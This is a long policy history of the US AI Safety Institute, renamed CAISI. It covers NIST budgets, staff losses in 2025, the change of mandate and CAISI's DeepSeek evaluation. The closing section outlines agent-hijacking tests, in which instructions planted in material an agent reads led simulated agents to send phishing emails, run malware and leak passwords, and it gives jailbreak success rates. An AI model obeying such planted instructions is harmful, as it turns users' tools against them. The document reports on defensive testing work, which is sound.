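Neither percentage is a good measure of what NIST lost. More than half of the drop came from earmarks, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) normally leaves out of its charts of the NIST budget. Without earmarks, NIST's funding fell by $75.5 million, or about 6 per cent. Its research funding fell by $33.3 million. If the AI Safety Institute received its full $10 million, the rest of NIST's research had $43.3 million less than the year before, a cut of almost 5 per cent before inflation.

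NIST could not spread that loss evenly. In line with the act and its explanatory statement, Szakal listed 16 areas in which NIST would keep spending at the 2023 level. They ranged from cybersecurity and quantum science to drone competitions and pyrrhotite, a mineral that makes concrete foundations crumble. The savings, including the institute's money, therefore had to come mostly from other work.

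Congress found money for other purposes in the same account, raising earmarks there by $160.3 million, 16 times the institute's maximum. Earmarks for outside construction fell by even more, so the increase does not show that every dollar for a university project came at the institute's expense. But legislators who wanted to give the institute new money had room in the account to do so.

### Buildings that fail federal standards

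NIST's laboratories were in poor condition. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, estimated in a report that about 63 per cent of NIST's research facilities fell short of federal standards for acceptable buildings. According to NIST's summary, the report found that the decay was causing "substantive delays in key technology and national security work", serious damage to costly equipment and a significant loss of staff productivity. In March 2024, as Congress was settling the budget, The Washington Post reported on a leaking roof, black mold, frequent blackouts and unreliable internet at NIST's offices.

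This matters more for NIST than for an agency staffed by lawyers, because precise measurement needs steady power, temperature and humidity. Testing an AI model is less sensitive to these conditions and can be done on rented computers, but it still needs reliable networks and people willing to work in the building.

The repair budget nevertheless fell by almost a third in fiscal 2024, from $130.0 million to $87.8 million. According to Szakal, recurring annual costs would take $54.6 million of that. The remaining $33.2 million had to cover everything else, including a maintenance backlog of more than $1 billion. At that rate, NIST would need about thirty years to clear the backlog, even if nothing else needed repair.

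Repairs and research come from separate accounts, so NIST could not simply move the institute's $10 million to its roofs. Repairs and research competed for money earlier, when appropriators divided a limited total among the agencies in their bill and then among each agency's accounts. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025), a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. The memo's purpose was to lobby for a larger NIST budget, but the repair figures support its concern.

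### The request for $47.7 million more

The Biden administration sent Congress its fiscal 2025 request on 11 March 2024, two days after the president signed the 2024 act. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) proposed a $47.7 million increase for AI, to raise the programme's funding from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and its positions from 28 to 72.

Part of the increase was for the institute, to build tests of dangerous capabilities, carry out evaluations, and run competitions and joint research on subjects such as red-teaming and watermarking (hiding a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it). The rest was for NIST's wider AI work, including testing facilities, technical guidance and help for organizations using the AI Risk Management Framework.

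The submission does not divide the $47.7 million between the two. The Department of Commerce's *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Would Strengthen Commerce Department's Mission* lists $50 million for the institute alone, out of $65 million for AI across the department. The $50 million is more than the whole increase for AI at NIST. The department may have rounded the $47.7 million up and credited all of it to the institute, or it may have included some existing money.

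Pay and benefits for new staff would have taken $5.7 million, or 12 per cent of the increase. The 44 new positions included 14 computer scientists, 12 information technology specialists and 10 social scientists, at salaries of up to about $164,000. NIST expected to fill the posts gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 33 full-time people in the first year. More than half of the increase would have gone outside NIST, with $13.5 million for research contracts and $14.0 million for grants. After the RAND affair, Congress had good reason to care how NIST would choose the recipients.

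NIST also told Congress that, with the increase, it would use its new testing facilities to evaluate three benchmarks in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029. Without the increase, it would evaluate none in any of those years. Budget submissions are partly meant to persuade, and these figures covered only work in facilities that NIST had yet to build. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024 without the increase.

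The administration planned to pay for all this by dropping earmarks, which would free $394.8 million compared with the 2023 level. That would let NIST spend more on AI, quantum research and its buildings while its total budget went down. The largest new item was $178.3 million to renovate a radiation physics building that supports the accuracy of every mammogram in the country. This was almost four times the increase for AI. But the plan depended on members of Congress giving up projects in their own states and districts, and they had just more than tripled the earmarks in NIST's research account.

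The AI request had wide support outside Congress. More than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups backed it in an April 2024 letter described by the Federation of American Scientists. By January 2025, Robusto counted over 90 supporters, including OpenAI, the data company Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The Senate committee agreed to fund NIST's request in full. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $83.5 million less than the request for all of NIST, and $45.0 million less than the 2024 level. But it proposed an increase for the research account, which funds the institute. The House total is therefore a poor guide to what its bill would have meant for AI, and the two chambers may have been closer on the institute than on NIST as a whole.

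They never settled the difference, and Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution in March 2025 instead of either bill. The resolution dropped $223 million in earmarks from the research account and, according to the Congressional Research Service, another $80 million from the construction account, nearly half of that account's total. This reduced NIST's budget by about a fifth, but funding for its own research and repairs did not change, nor did the AI Safety Institute's maximum of $10 million. Level funding still bought less each year because of inflation, which NIST had estimated would add $26.0 million to the research account's costs in fiscal 2025.

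### The Technology Modernization Fund

By then the institute had found a second $10 million in the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 so that agencies could replace old computer systems without waiting for the yearly budget. Agencies apply with a project, and a board of government technology officials decides which to support and releases the money in stages. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found that the board had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects by the end of fiscal 2025.

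The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, announced the institute's award in July 2024. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) also announced $3.8 million for the Energy Department to replace a 15-year-old data system for nuclear emergencies, a typical project for the fund. The institute had no old system to replace, so the case for its award was that agencies lacked a standard way to evaluate AI before using it. If the institute developed the tests, other agencies would not each have to develop their own.

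GSA predicted that this would save the government "billions of dollars", but the fund's record is a reason for caution. According to GAO, as of June 2025, 24 of the fund's projects were expected to save a total of about $1.06 billion and had saved about $13.5 million, though GAO did not find the slow start surprising. Savings from avoiding bad AI purchases would be especially hard to measure, because nobody can know which purchases an agency would otherwise have made.

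The award had a narrower purpose than the institute's appropriation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the center's costs, describes the award as money for good risk-management practice and model evaluation, so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. In practice the two purposes overlapped a good deal. For example, a test of whether a model can find security flaws is useful both to an agency considering buying the model and to officials worried about hackers.

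Unlike the $10 million in the 2024 act, this money did not come out of NIST's other research, but it was temporary. Stevens called it a "one-time grant", and the Institute for Progress calls it a loan. Stevens told FedScoop that serious investment in AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

Published figures for the center's budget differ because some include the fund's $10 million and others don't. The center received that money over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year if it was spread evenly. Adding that to the appropriation of up to $10 million gives the Institute for Progress figure of about $15 million for 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) counts only the appropriation and gives $10 million for each year from 2024 to 2026. Once the fund's money runs out, the center will need about $5 million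 more a year from Congress to keep spending at the same rate.

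## Early 2025: the founding order is revoked and staff are lost

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 of President Biden's other orders and memoranda. The new order's statement of purpose criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but did not mention AI. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the AI order, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), it was unclear what would come next.

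Three days later Trump signed an order specifically about AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done to carry out Biden's order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". The advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan, so the institute could expect months of uncertainty.

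### What ended and what survived

Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions to agencies. It does not withdraw guidance they have already published, or take away powers that Congress gave them. ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, went through the main parts of Biden's policy:

| Part of Biden's policy | Position in late January 2025 |
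|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 but never finished it; Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped it |
| Reports from cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finished it; also frozen |
| NIST's published guidance on generative AI | Likely to survive |
| Rules for the government's own use of AI | The White House budget office had 60 days to revise them |
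| Trial of a national computing resource for AI researchers | Likely to continue for existing projects, perhaps without new ones |
| AI Safety Institute | Still at work, but likely to face intense scrutiny |

The compulsory part of the policy was the easiest to stop because the Biden administration had not finished its rules. One obscure provision of Biden's order still had to be dealt with, an amendment to a 2015 order on sanctions against hackers. The 2015 order rested on a declared national emergency, and in March Trump reported to Congress, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), that the emergency was still in force.

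The institute survived because the order had not created it. ARI explained that the Commerce Department had set it up within NIST under powers the department already had. NIST (2024) was careful to say only that the department established the institute "following" the order. Trump's revocation also stated that it did not affect any authority the law gives a department or its head.

That authority protected the institute from the revocation, but the Commerce secretary could still close it. ARI expected the administration to keep some version of the institute, probably under a new name that emphasized innovation and American leadership. ARI expected this partly because the institute had support from industry. More than 45 companies and other organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had backed a campaign to write it into law.

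### The director leaves and staff miss the Paris summit

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the administration's plans for the institute were still unclear. Kelly wrote on LinkedIn that its future was "bright" and its mission "vital to the future of AI innovation".

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also left at the start of the year, to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body, and Trump had not named a successor. Neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute therefore had a permanent head to argue for its staff when mass dismissals were reported two weeks after Kelly's departure.

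The institute also missed the international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that the administration had cancelled the staff's trips. Three months earlier, the institute had hosted the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco.

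The administration dropped plans to send institute staff, along with other officials from Commerce and from the Department of Homeland Security. The delegation still included AI advisers from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which suggests that the White House wanted its own advisers to speak for the country on AI. The institute's absence may also have been a snub, but it is weak evidence of any plan to close the institute.

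### How the administration reduced the workforce

The administration relied mainly on voluntary departures, dismissals of recent hires and a freeze on hiring.

On 28 January, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed federal workers an offer of "deferred resignation" with the subject "A Fork in the Road". According to GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes*, employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September could go on leave and keep their salary and benefits until then. Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026) reports that about 154,000 people, or 7 per cent of the federal workforce, left this way. The offer was presumably most attractive to people close to retirement and to those who could easily find other work, as many AI specialists could.

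The dismissed employees were on probation, which typically lasts a year, and had weaker protection than established staff. Dismissing people because they are on probation means choosing them by start date, regardless of their skills or the importance of their work.

The hiring freeze made it hard to replace anyone who left. It exempted national security and public safety posts, and OPM's director could grant other exemptions. In late February the White House also told agencies to plan larger layoffs and to hire no more than one person for every four who left, AIP reported. A year later the freeze was still in place with no end date, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). New employees in 2025 made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at any science agency Zhang examined.

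These methods were especially hard on a new office. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) put the institute's staff at about 30 in January 2025, split between Washington and San Francisco. Rob Reich, its former senior adviser, thought he was about the fifth person to join, in April 2024. If he was right, about 25 of the 30 had been there for less than a year in February 2025. A few of them may have been on loan from universities or other employers, as Reich was, and so not on federal probation. Still, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that most of the staff were probationary and that the expected dismissals could be "fatal" to the institute.

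The institute was also still assembling its teams, so a freeze would have harmed it more than an established laboratory, which can lose a few people and delay some projects. A freeze at 30 people would have kept the institute far below the size its founders had planned.

### From 497 expected dismissals to 73

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about 15 per cent of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its programme under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted".

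The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave the number as "as many as roughly 500". It reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not made a final decision on how many to dismiss. Later accounts often repeated the figure of 497 as though the dismissals had happened.

On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about one in seven of the number reported in February. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that "no technical staff were included". Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) described the 42 as people hired under CHIPS Act provisions that let NIST recruit specialists, so some may have had technical backgrounds even if they did not hold technical jobs.

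Many more people left NIST in other ways:

| Date | What the figure counts | People |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | Dismissals NIST was reported to be preparing | 497 |
| 3 March 2025 | Probationary employees dismissed | 73 |
| May 2025 | Reduction in NIST staff through voluntary departures and losses of probationary employees | About 420 |
| End of 2025 | Everyone who had left NIST during the year | More than 700 |

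The May figure comes from budget slides that Christopher Szakal of NIST presented in June 2025. It includes people who took deferred resignation, early retirement or a payment to leave. If the 73 dismissals in March were the only ones, about 350 of the 420 left voluntarily, though some may have gone because they feared dismissal. Zhang found that only about 80 of the year's 700 departures came through deferred resignation, but warned that the personnel data might be incomplete. NIST recorded no "reductions in force", the formal layoffs that federal agencies use to abolish posts.

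NIST therefore lost more people than the February reports had predicted, but mostly not through the mass dismissal they described. The difference affects who left, because managers choose which posts to abolish in a planned layoff but have little control over who accepts an offer to leave. The people with the best prospects elsewhere may go first.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works on cybersecurity and computing standards, also lost staff. Its director, Kevin Stine, said in January 2026 that it had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop. Assuming it hired almost no one in that time, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff. The institute relied on colleagues there for help with voluntary standards.

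The institute's own losses are much less clear. It lost Kelly, and Reich had gone in January. The report that the March dismissals included no technical staff suggests that the people who tested models kept their jobs in that round, but 31 of the 73 dismissed worked outside the CHIPS offices, and some of them could have been the institute's policy or administrative staff. Neither NIST's figure of 420 nor the personnel data that Zhang used includes a separate count for the institute. If the institute lost staff at NIST's overall rate of 17 per cent, about five people left, but there is no good reason to assume that an office of 30 followed the average.

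A smaller appropriation did not cause these staff losses. The full-year continuing resolution, which Trump signed on 15 March, twelve days after the dismissals, left the institute's maximum funding unchanged.

### A general rule or a targeted cut

The administration said it was cutting staff because the federal workforce as a whole was too large. When the National Science Foundation dismissed 170 probationary employees and experts in February, its spokesman cited Trump's executive order on reducing the workforce, according to FedScoop's *NSF terminates 170 probationary employees, experts amid mass federal firings*. That order supported the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk.

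The pattern across agencies fits this explanation, since most of the people who left did not work on AI. The federal civilian workforce fell by about 10 per cent between January 2025 and early 2026. Zhang's figures show that NIST lost more, 17 per cent, but that the National Science Foundation lost over 30 per cent, and the weather and ocean agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Geological Survey each lost around 20 per cent. The Energy Department lost 15 per cent.

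House Democrats also wrote that the Commerce Department was looking to cut up to 20 per cent of its staff at the direction of the White House budget office, in a letter reproduced by Lambert in *Letter from April McClain Delaney and Zoe Lofgren*. A department-wide target would have put pressure on NIST regardless of anyone's views on AI safety.

Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce secretary, had shown no hostility to NIST's AI work. At his confirmation hearing in January, he praised its scientists as people who "understand AI technology" and spoke in favour of voluntary standards. He took office the same week the reports of mass dismissals appeared.

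There are some grounds for suspecting that the institute was a target, but they do not show that Musk or anyone else picked out its staff for dismissal, and the March dismissals suggest that no one did. Trump had just revoked the order the institute was helping to carry out, and his advisers were reviewing its work. Musk had influence over federal staffing while owning a competitor of the companies that worked most closely with the institute. Meyer pointed out that Musk's companies xAI and Tesla had not joined the institute's consortium, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had.

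There is a stronger case that the CHIPS programme was singled out at NIST. It accounted for more than half of the dismissals, and Trump promised to dismantle the CHIPS Act the same week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). But the evidence is mixed, because the CHIPS offices were new and full of recent hires.

The threat to the institute therefore most likely came from a general rule applied with little thought for its effects. A rule against recent hires harms new fields more than old ones, and in early 2025 AI testing was among the newest parts of the government. The administration could have made allowances for this. For example, the hiring freeze had a national security exemption, which might well have covered people who tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

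### What the courts changed

The first rulings came in late February, just before NIST dismissed its 73 employees. A federal judge in California found that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss staff, and told it to withdraw its instructions to several of them. OPM changed its guidance to say that it was not requiring any agency to fire probationary employees.

Agencies reacted to the ruling differently. On 3 March the National Science Foundation announced that it was reinstating dozens of the people it had dismissed, according to Axios' *National Science Foundation is reinstating fired probationary employees* (2025). The Commerce Department dismissed NIST's employees the same day. "NIST apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it," one affected employee said. The ruling named six agencies and departments, and neither NIST nor Commerce was among them. It also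 concerned orders from OPM, so it did not clearly stop an agency from dismissing people on its own authority.

About ten days later, judges in California and Maryland went further and ordered several agencies to offer dismissed probationary employees their jobs back. AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) lists NIST among the agencies covered by the Maryland order. That order was due to expire on 27 March unless the judge extended it, and the White House appealed. Some agencies complied by putting employees on paid leave, so they received their salaries but did no work.

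Zhang reported that a court eventually ruled the mass dismissals illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of the people affected. Some employees were dismissed and reinstated several times, and some did not return to work until December. NIST's slides from June 2025 still listed "reductions in probationary staff" among the agency's losses, which suggests that not everyone had returned.

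The rulings could not have restored NIST's staff because they covered at most 73 of the 420 people it had lost by May. Nobody could sue to bring back colleagues who had chosen to leave. The California judge noted that formal reductions in force were legal, so agencies could still make large cuts if they followed the proper procedure. The Commerce Department issued layoff notices under this procedure during the government shutdown that autumn, but a court and then Congress blocked them.

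### The warnings and what followed

The February reports alarmed advocates of AI safety. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, called the plan an "alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop AI responsibly. He told Meyer that the government would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI, while the savings would be "trivial". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

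Green-Lowe was right that the savings would be small. NIST had earlier budgeted $5.7 million in pay and benefits for the equivalent of 33 new AI staff, or about $173,000 each. At that rate the institute's 30 people cost around $5.2 million a year, less than half of one per cent of NIST's budget.

Industry groups, including the Telecommunications Industry Association and TechNet, which represents technology companies, also objected after the March dismissals, though they were concerned with NIST as a whole. In April, three House Democrats and 19 colleagues asked Lutnick to explain the dismissals and the further layoffs they expected, according to Machine Design's *NIST Staffing Cuts Raise Congressional Concern* (2025). *Cutting NIST's Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank,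 also opposed the cuts, on grounds of competition with America's rivals.

Kelly, the former official who knew the institute best, was more optimistic in public. But she also wrote that no other group in the government could match its technical skill, which implied that other agencies could not easily take over its work if it closed.

The institute survived, contrary to the most dramatic predictions, including Meyer's comment that it seemed "effectively done for". The U.S. Department of Commerce says it renamed the institute in June 2025 and kept it as the industry's main point of contact for testing. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* later invited AI experts to join the center, including as federal employees. According to NIST, the center was still assessing Chinese models, working with its British counterpart and drafting guidance in 2026.

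The people who gave the warnings in February were responding to a plan to dismiss 497 people. The administration dismissed 73, but this does not mean they misread the situation. The protests may have helped to change the administration's mind, or officials may have realized for themselves which staff they needed. Axios noted at the time that DOGE sometimes asked people to come back after discovering their work was critical.

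The warnings about lost expertise were better founded. Lawfare pointed out that the dismissals put at risk the Biden administration's plan to hire more than 500 AI and technology specialists across the government by September 2025. Most of the 497 people on NIST's reported list were not AI specialists, so the similar numbers are a coincidence. But the institute had been competing with AI companies for the same few people, and it could now offer them neither high pay nor much job security. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

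## From "safety" to "standards and innovation": the new mandate of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The office stayed inside NIST, and Congress had no say in the change. Lutnick justified it in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples of such censorship or regulations. Most of the announcement was a list of six tasks, several of which the institute already did.

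### The old tasks and the new ones

The institute's strategy of May 2024 rested on two principles, which the U.S. Department of Commerce stated as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". According to MeriTalk's summary that summer, the institute researched ways to measure safety, tested models, and wrote guidelines on testing and on reducing risks, including how to authenticate content and detect AI-generated material.

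| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Testing models and reducing risks | Measuring and improving the security of AI systems | Kept, but narrower |
| AI-generated content | Authentication and detection | Not on the list | Dropped |
| Model tests | Safety in general, with most effort on national security | Capabilities that may threaten national security, especially "demonstrable risks" | Kept, but narrower |
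| Agreements with companies | Voluntary | Voluntary | Kept |
| Other agencies | Joint tests through the TRAINS taskforce | Joint tests and test methods | Kept |
| Foreign models | Not among its stated goals | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Bringing countries' tests closer together | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of AI standards | New purpose |

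The center no longer had AI-generated content in its mandate, but its parent agency, NIST, continued to work on it. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory was still running evaluations of deepfakes in March 2026.

It is harder to judge how much the new mandate narrowed the tests. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention nuclear weapons or a model's ability to copy itself, which the companies had agreed in 2023 to have tested, though the words "such as" leave room for them. The institute had already put national security first in Paul Christiano's brief as head of AI safety and in its joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the new wording described much of what its testers already did.

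The international task changed most. The institute had hoped that its international network would lead countries to accept each other's test results. CAISI was instead to "represent U.S. interests" against foreign rules that burden American companies, which is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement.

First reactions stressed continuity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the office's main role "more or less the same". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the office's core mission and asked Congress to give it enough money and authority. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, however, saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation". He also called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised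 in the same statement both to free innovators from security standards and to hold them to such standards.

### Was safety a pretext for censorship?

Lutnick did not argue his case at any length, but Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President JD Vance had already done so.

When the Senate Commerce Committee considered a bill in July 2024 to write the institute into law, MeriTalk reported that Cruz complained about NIST's new guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of "systemic biases" among the risks that developers should manage. To manage misinformation, developers have to train a model to treat some claims as false, and somebody has to decide which claims. If the federal government publishes the list of risks, developers who want federal contracts, or want to avoid trouble, have a reason to decide as officials would.

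Vance made a related point in his February 2025 speech to the Paris summit, reproduced in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He distinguished between keeping a predator away from a child online and keeping an adult away from an opinion "that the government thinks is misinformation", and accused the European Union of confusing the two. As an American example, he cited an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black, which he took as a sign of companies and governments pushing social agendas through AI.

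This argument has some force against NIST's general guidance but is much weaker against the institute. The documents Cruz attacked were mostly about the use of AI across the economy, and companies were free to ignore them. The institute's published test of Claude measured whether the model could hack, help with biology and write software, and did not score its politics. The image generator was a company's mistake, and neither Vance nor Lutnick connected it to anything the institute had done.

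Cruz got part of what he wanted in 2024, when the committee accepted an amendment directing the president to bar federal guidance saying, for example, that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" (Transformer, *Senate Commerce Committee advances*). IT Brew (2024) reported that critics said the amendment was meant to undo protections in President Biden's executive order.

### Was it regulation by another route?

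Everyone agreed that the institute had no power over companies, but critics worried that it would gain some or that others would turn its advice into rules. In November 2024 Cruz asked the attorney general to investigate a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, for lobbying without registering as a foreign agent. In his letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he wrote that the centre had helped shape the institute's draft guidance on misuse, which he expected to "act as a regulatory framework" for companies. He also noted that the institute had agreed to align its tests with Britain's, and feared that European ideas about AI would lead to European rules on speech.

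There were signs of movement in that direction. Biden had used a defense law to demand reports from developers, the best available example of regulation in the name of national security. An earlier bill from John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, would have had NIST monitor for dangerous AI activity and given the Commerce Department enforcement powers, according to Government Technology. Cruz's office also objected to the first draft of a Texas AI bill. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the draft would have required testing before companies could use an AI system and adopted "so-called 'safety' standards".

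The bill's sponsors replied that they did not want this. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, said the bill would make permanent an institute "already developing voluntary guidelines and tests". Todd Young, a Republican, said voluntary standards would create a "fertile environment" for innovation. Their answer does not address what a later Congress might do, but anyone worried about that can oppose a compulsory law if one is proposed. The worry is a poor reason to stop measuring what models can do, since legislators without measurements may well write worse laws.

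### Who gains from government testing?

The objection that safety regulation could favour large companies was probably the most serious of the three. Vance told the Paris audience that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit. He said smaller firms faced endless legal costs under Europe's data protection law, and that some blocked European users.

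Cruz turned this into a sequence of steps in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*:

1. AI companies describe their products as uniquely powerful and dangerous.
2. They place former employees in Congress and the executive branch, who write frameworks for using those products responsibly.
3. The companies applaud the new bureaucracy.
4. The rules protect them from smaller competitors, and innovation moves to China.

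Economists call this regulatory capture. Cruz added that the "existential dangers are all theoretical" and that AI had never caused such damage, though he accepted cybersecurity as a real risk. The phrase "demonstrable risks" in Lutnick's announcement closely matches that view.

Free-market and business groups liked the change of direction. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for breaking with earlier summits, where "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or pause AI development. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

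Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the 2024 bill. Supporters of the institute could cite this as evidence that testing does not stifle the industry, but it does not rebut Cruz, whose theory predicts that leading firms would endorse the bill. Government Technology gave him some support when it described technology lobbyists who wanted a government-backed testing process that would lend AI companies legitimacy and leave them free to operate as they liked.

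A compulsory test would raise costs for smaller AI companies, because a startup has fewer lawyers and engineers to spare for it. The institute's test was optional, so a startup could decline it and still sell its product. The strongest argument that the test could hurt smaller companies is that a startup that declined might have lost some business if customers came to treat federal testing as a seal of approval. The new mandate did not remove that risk. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, and NIST has since arranged for it to support evaluations when the General Services Administration buys AI for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. A test that influences government purchases is worth more to the companies that get one.

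### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. The plan criticized Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also gave CAISI a great deal of work. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, CAISI counted seventeen tasks for itself. The main ones appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, and in slides from NIST (2026):

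- evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate";
- build national security evaluations and keep them up to date;
- help to collect and share intelligence on foreign AI projects;
- work with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (finding out why a model behaves as it does), on control, and on resistance to attack;
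- help to organize a hackathon where academics look for flaws in AI systems;
- write guidelines for agencies that want to evaluate AI for their own purposes;
- bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods;
- help to write standards for high-security AI data centers.

The plan came with no money of its own, and the office had about 30 people before the departures of early 2025.

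Some of these tasks are traditional AI safety research with a different justification. The plan states that the inner workings of advanced AI are "poorly understood", which makes such systems hard to rely on where lives are at stake. The think tank LawAI welcomed the sections on weapons risks, interpretability and standards, and judged that the interpretability proposals would probably help secure advanced models.

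The censorship complaint was directed at NIST as a whole. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

The plan recommended that regulators explore, over time, the use of evaluations in applying existing law to AI. This was a modest proposal, but it went further than one might expect from an administration that had just accused its predecessor of using security as a cover for regulation. It also opened the kind of path from testing to regulation that Cruz had warned about.

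### The first DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first large evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. R1 had attracted worldwide attention that January because it came close to American models and anyone could download it. CAISI compared the three with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including some that were public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

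NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported these main results:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks |
| Cost | One US model of similar ability cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions |
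| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique, against 8% for US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January |

In an agent hijacking test, the testers give the model an ordinary job, such as handling email, and plant instructions in the material it reads. Hijacked agents in CAISI's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The institute had published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, before the new mandate. The jailbreak tests also had a precedent in the 2024 test of Claude.

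The office's political test was new. It scored how closely a model's answers matched narratives that the testers considered inaccurate, soon after Lutnick had said he was freeing the office from "censorship". The test is defensible, because a buyer may reasonably want to know about a foreign government's control over what a model will say. But it requires federal employees to judge political statements, which the institute's test of Claude did not.

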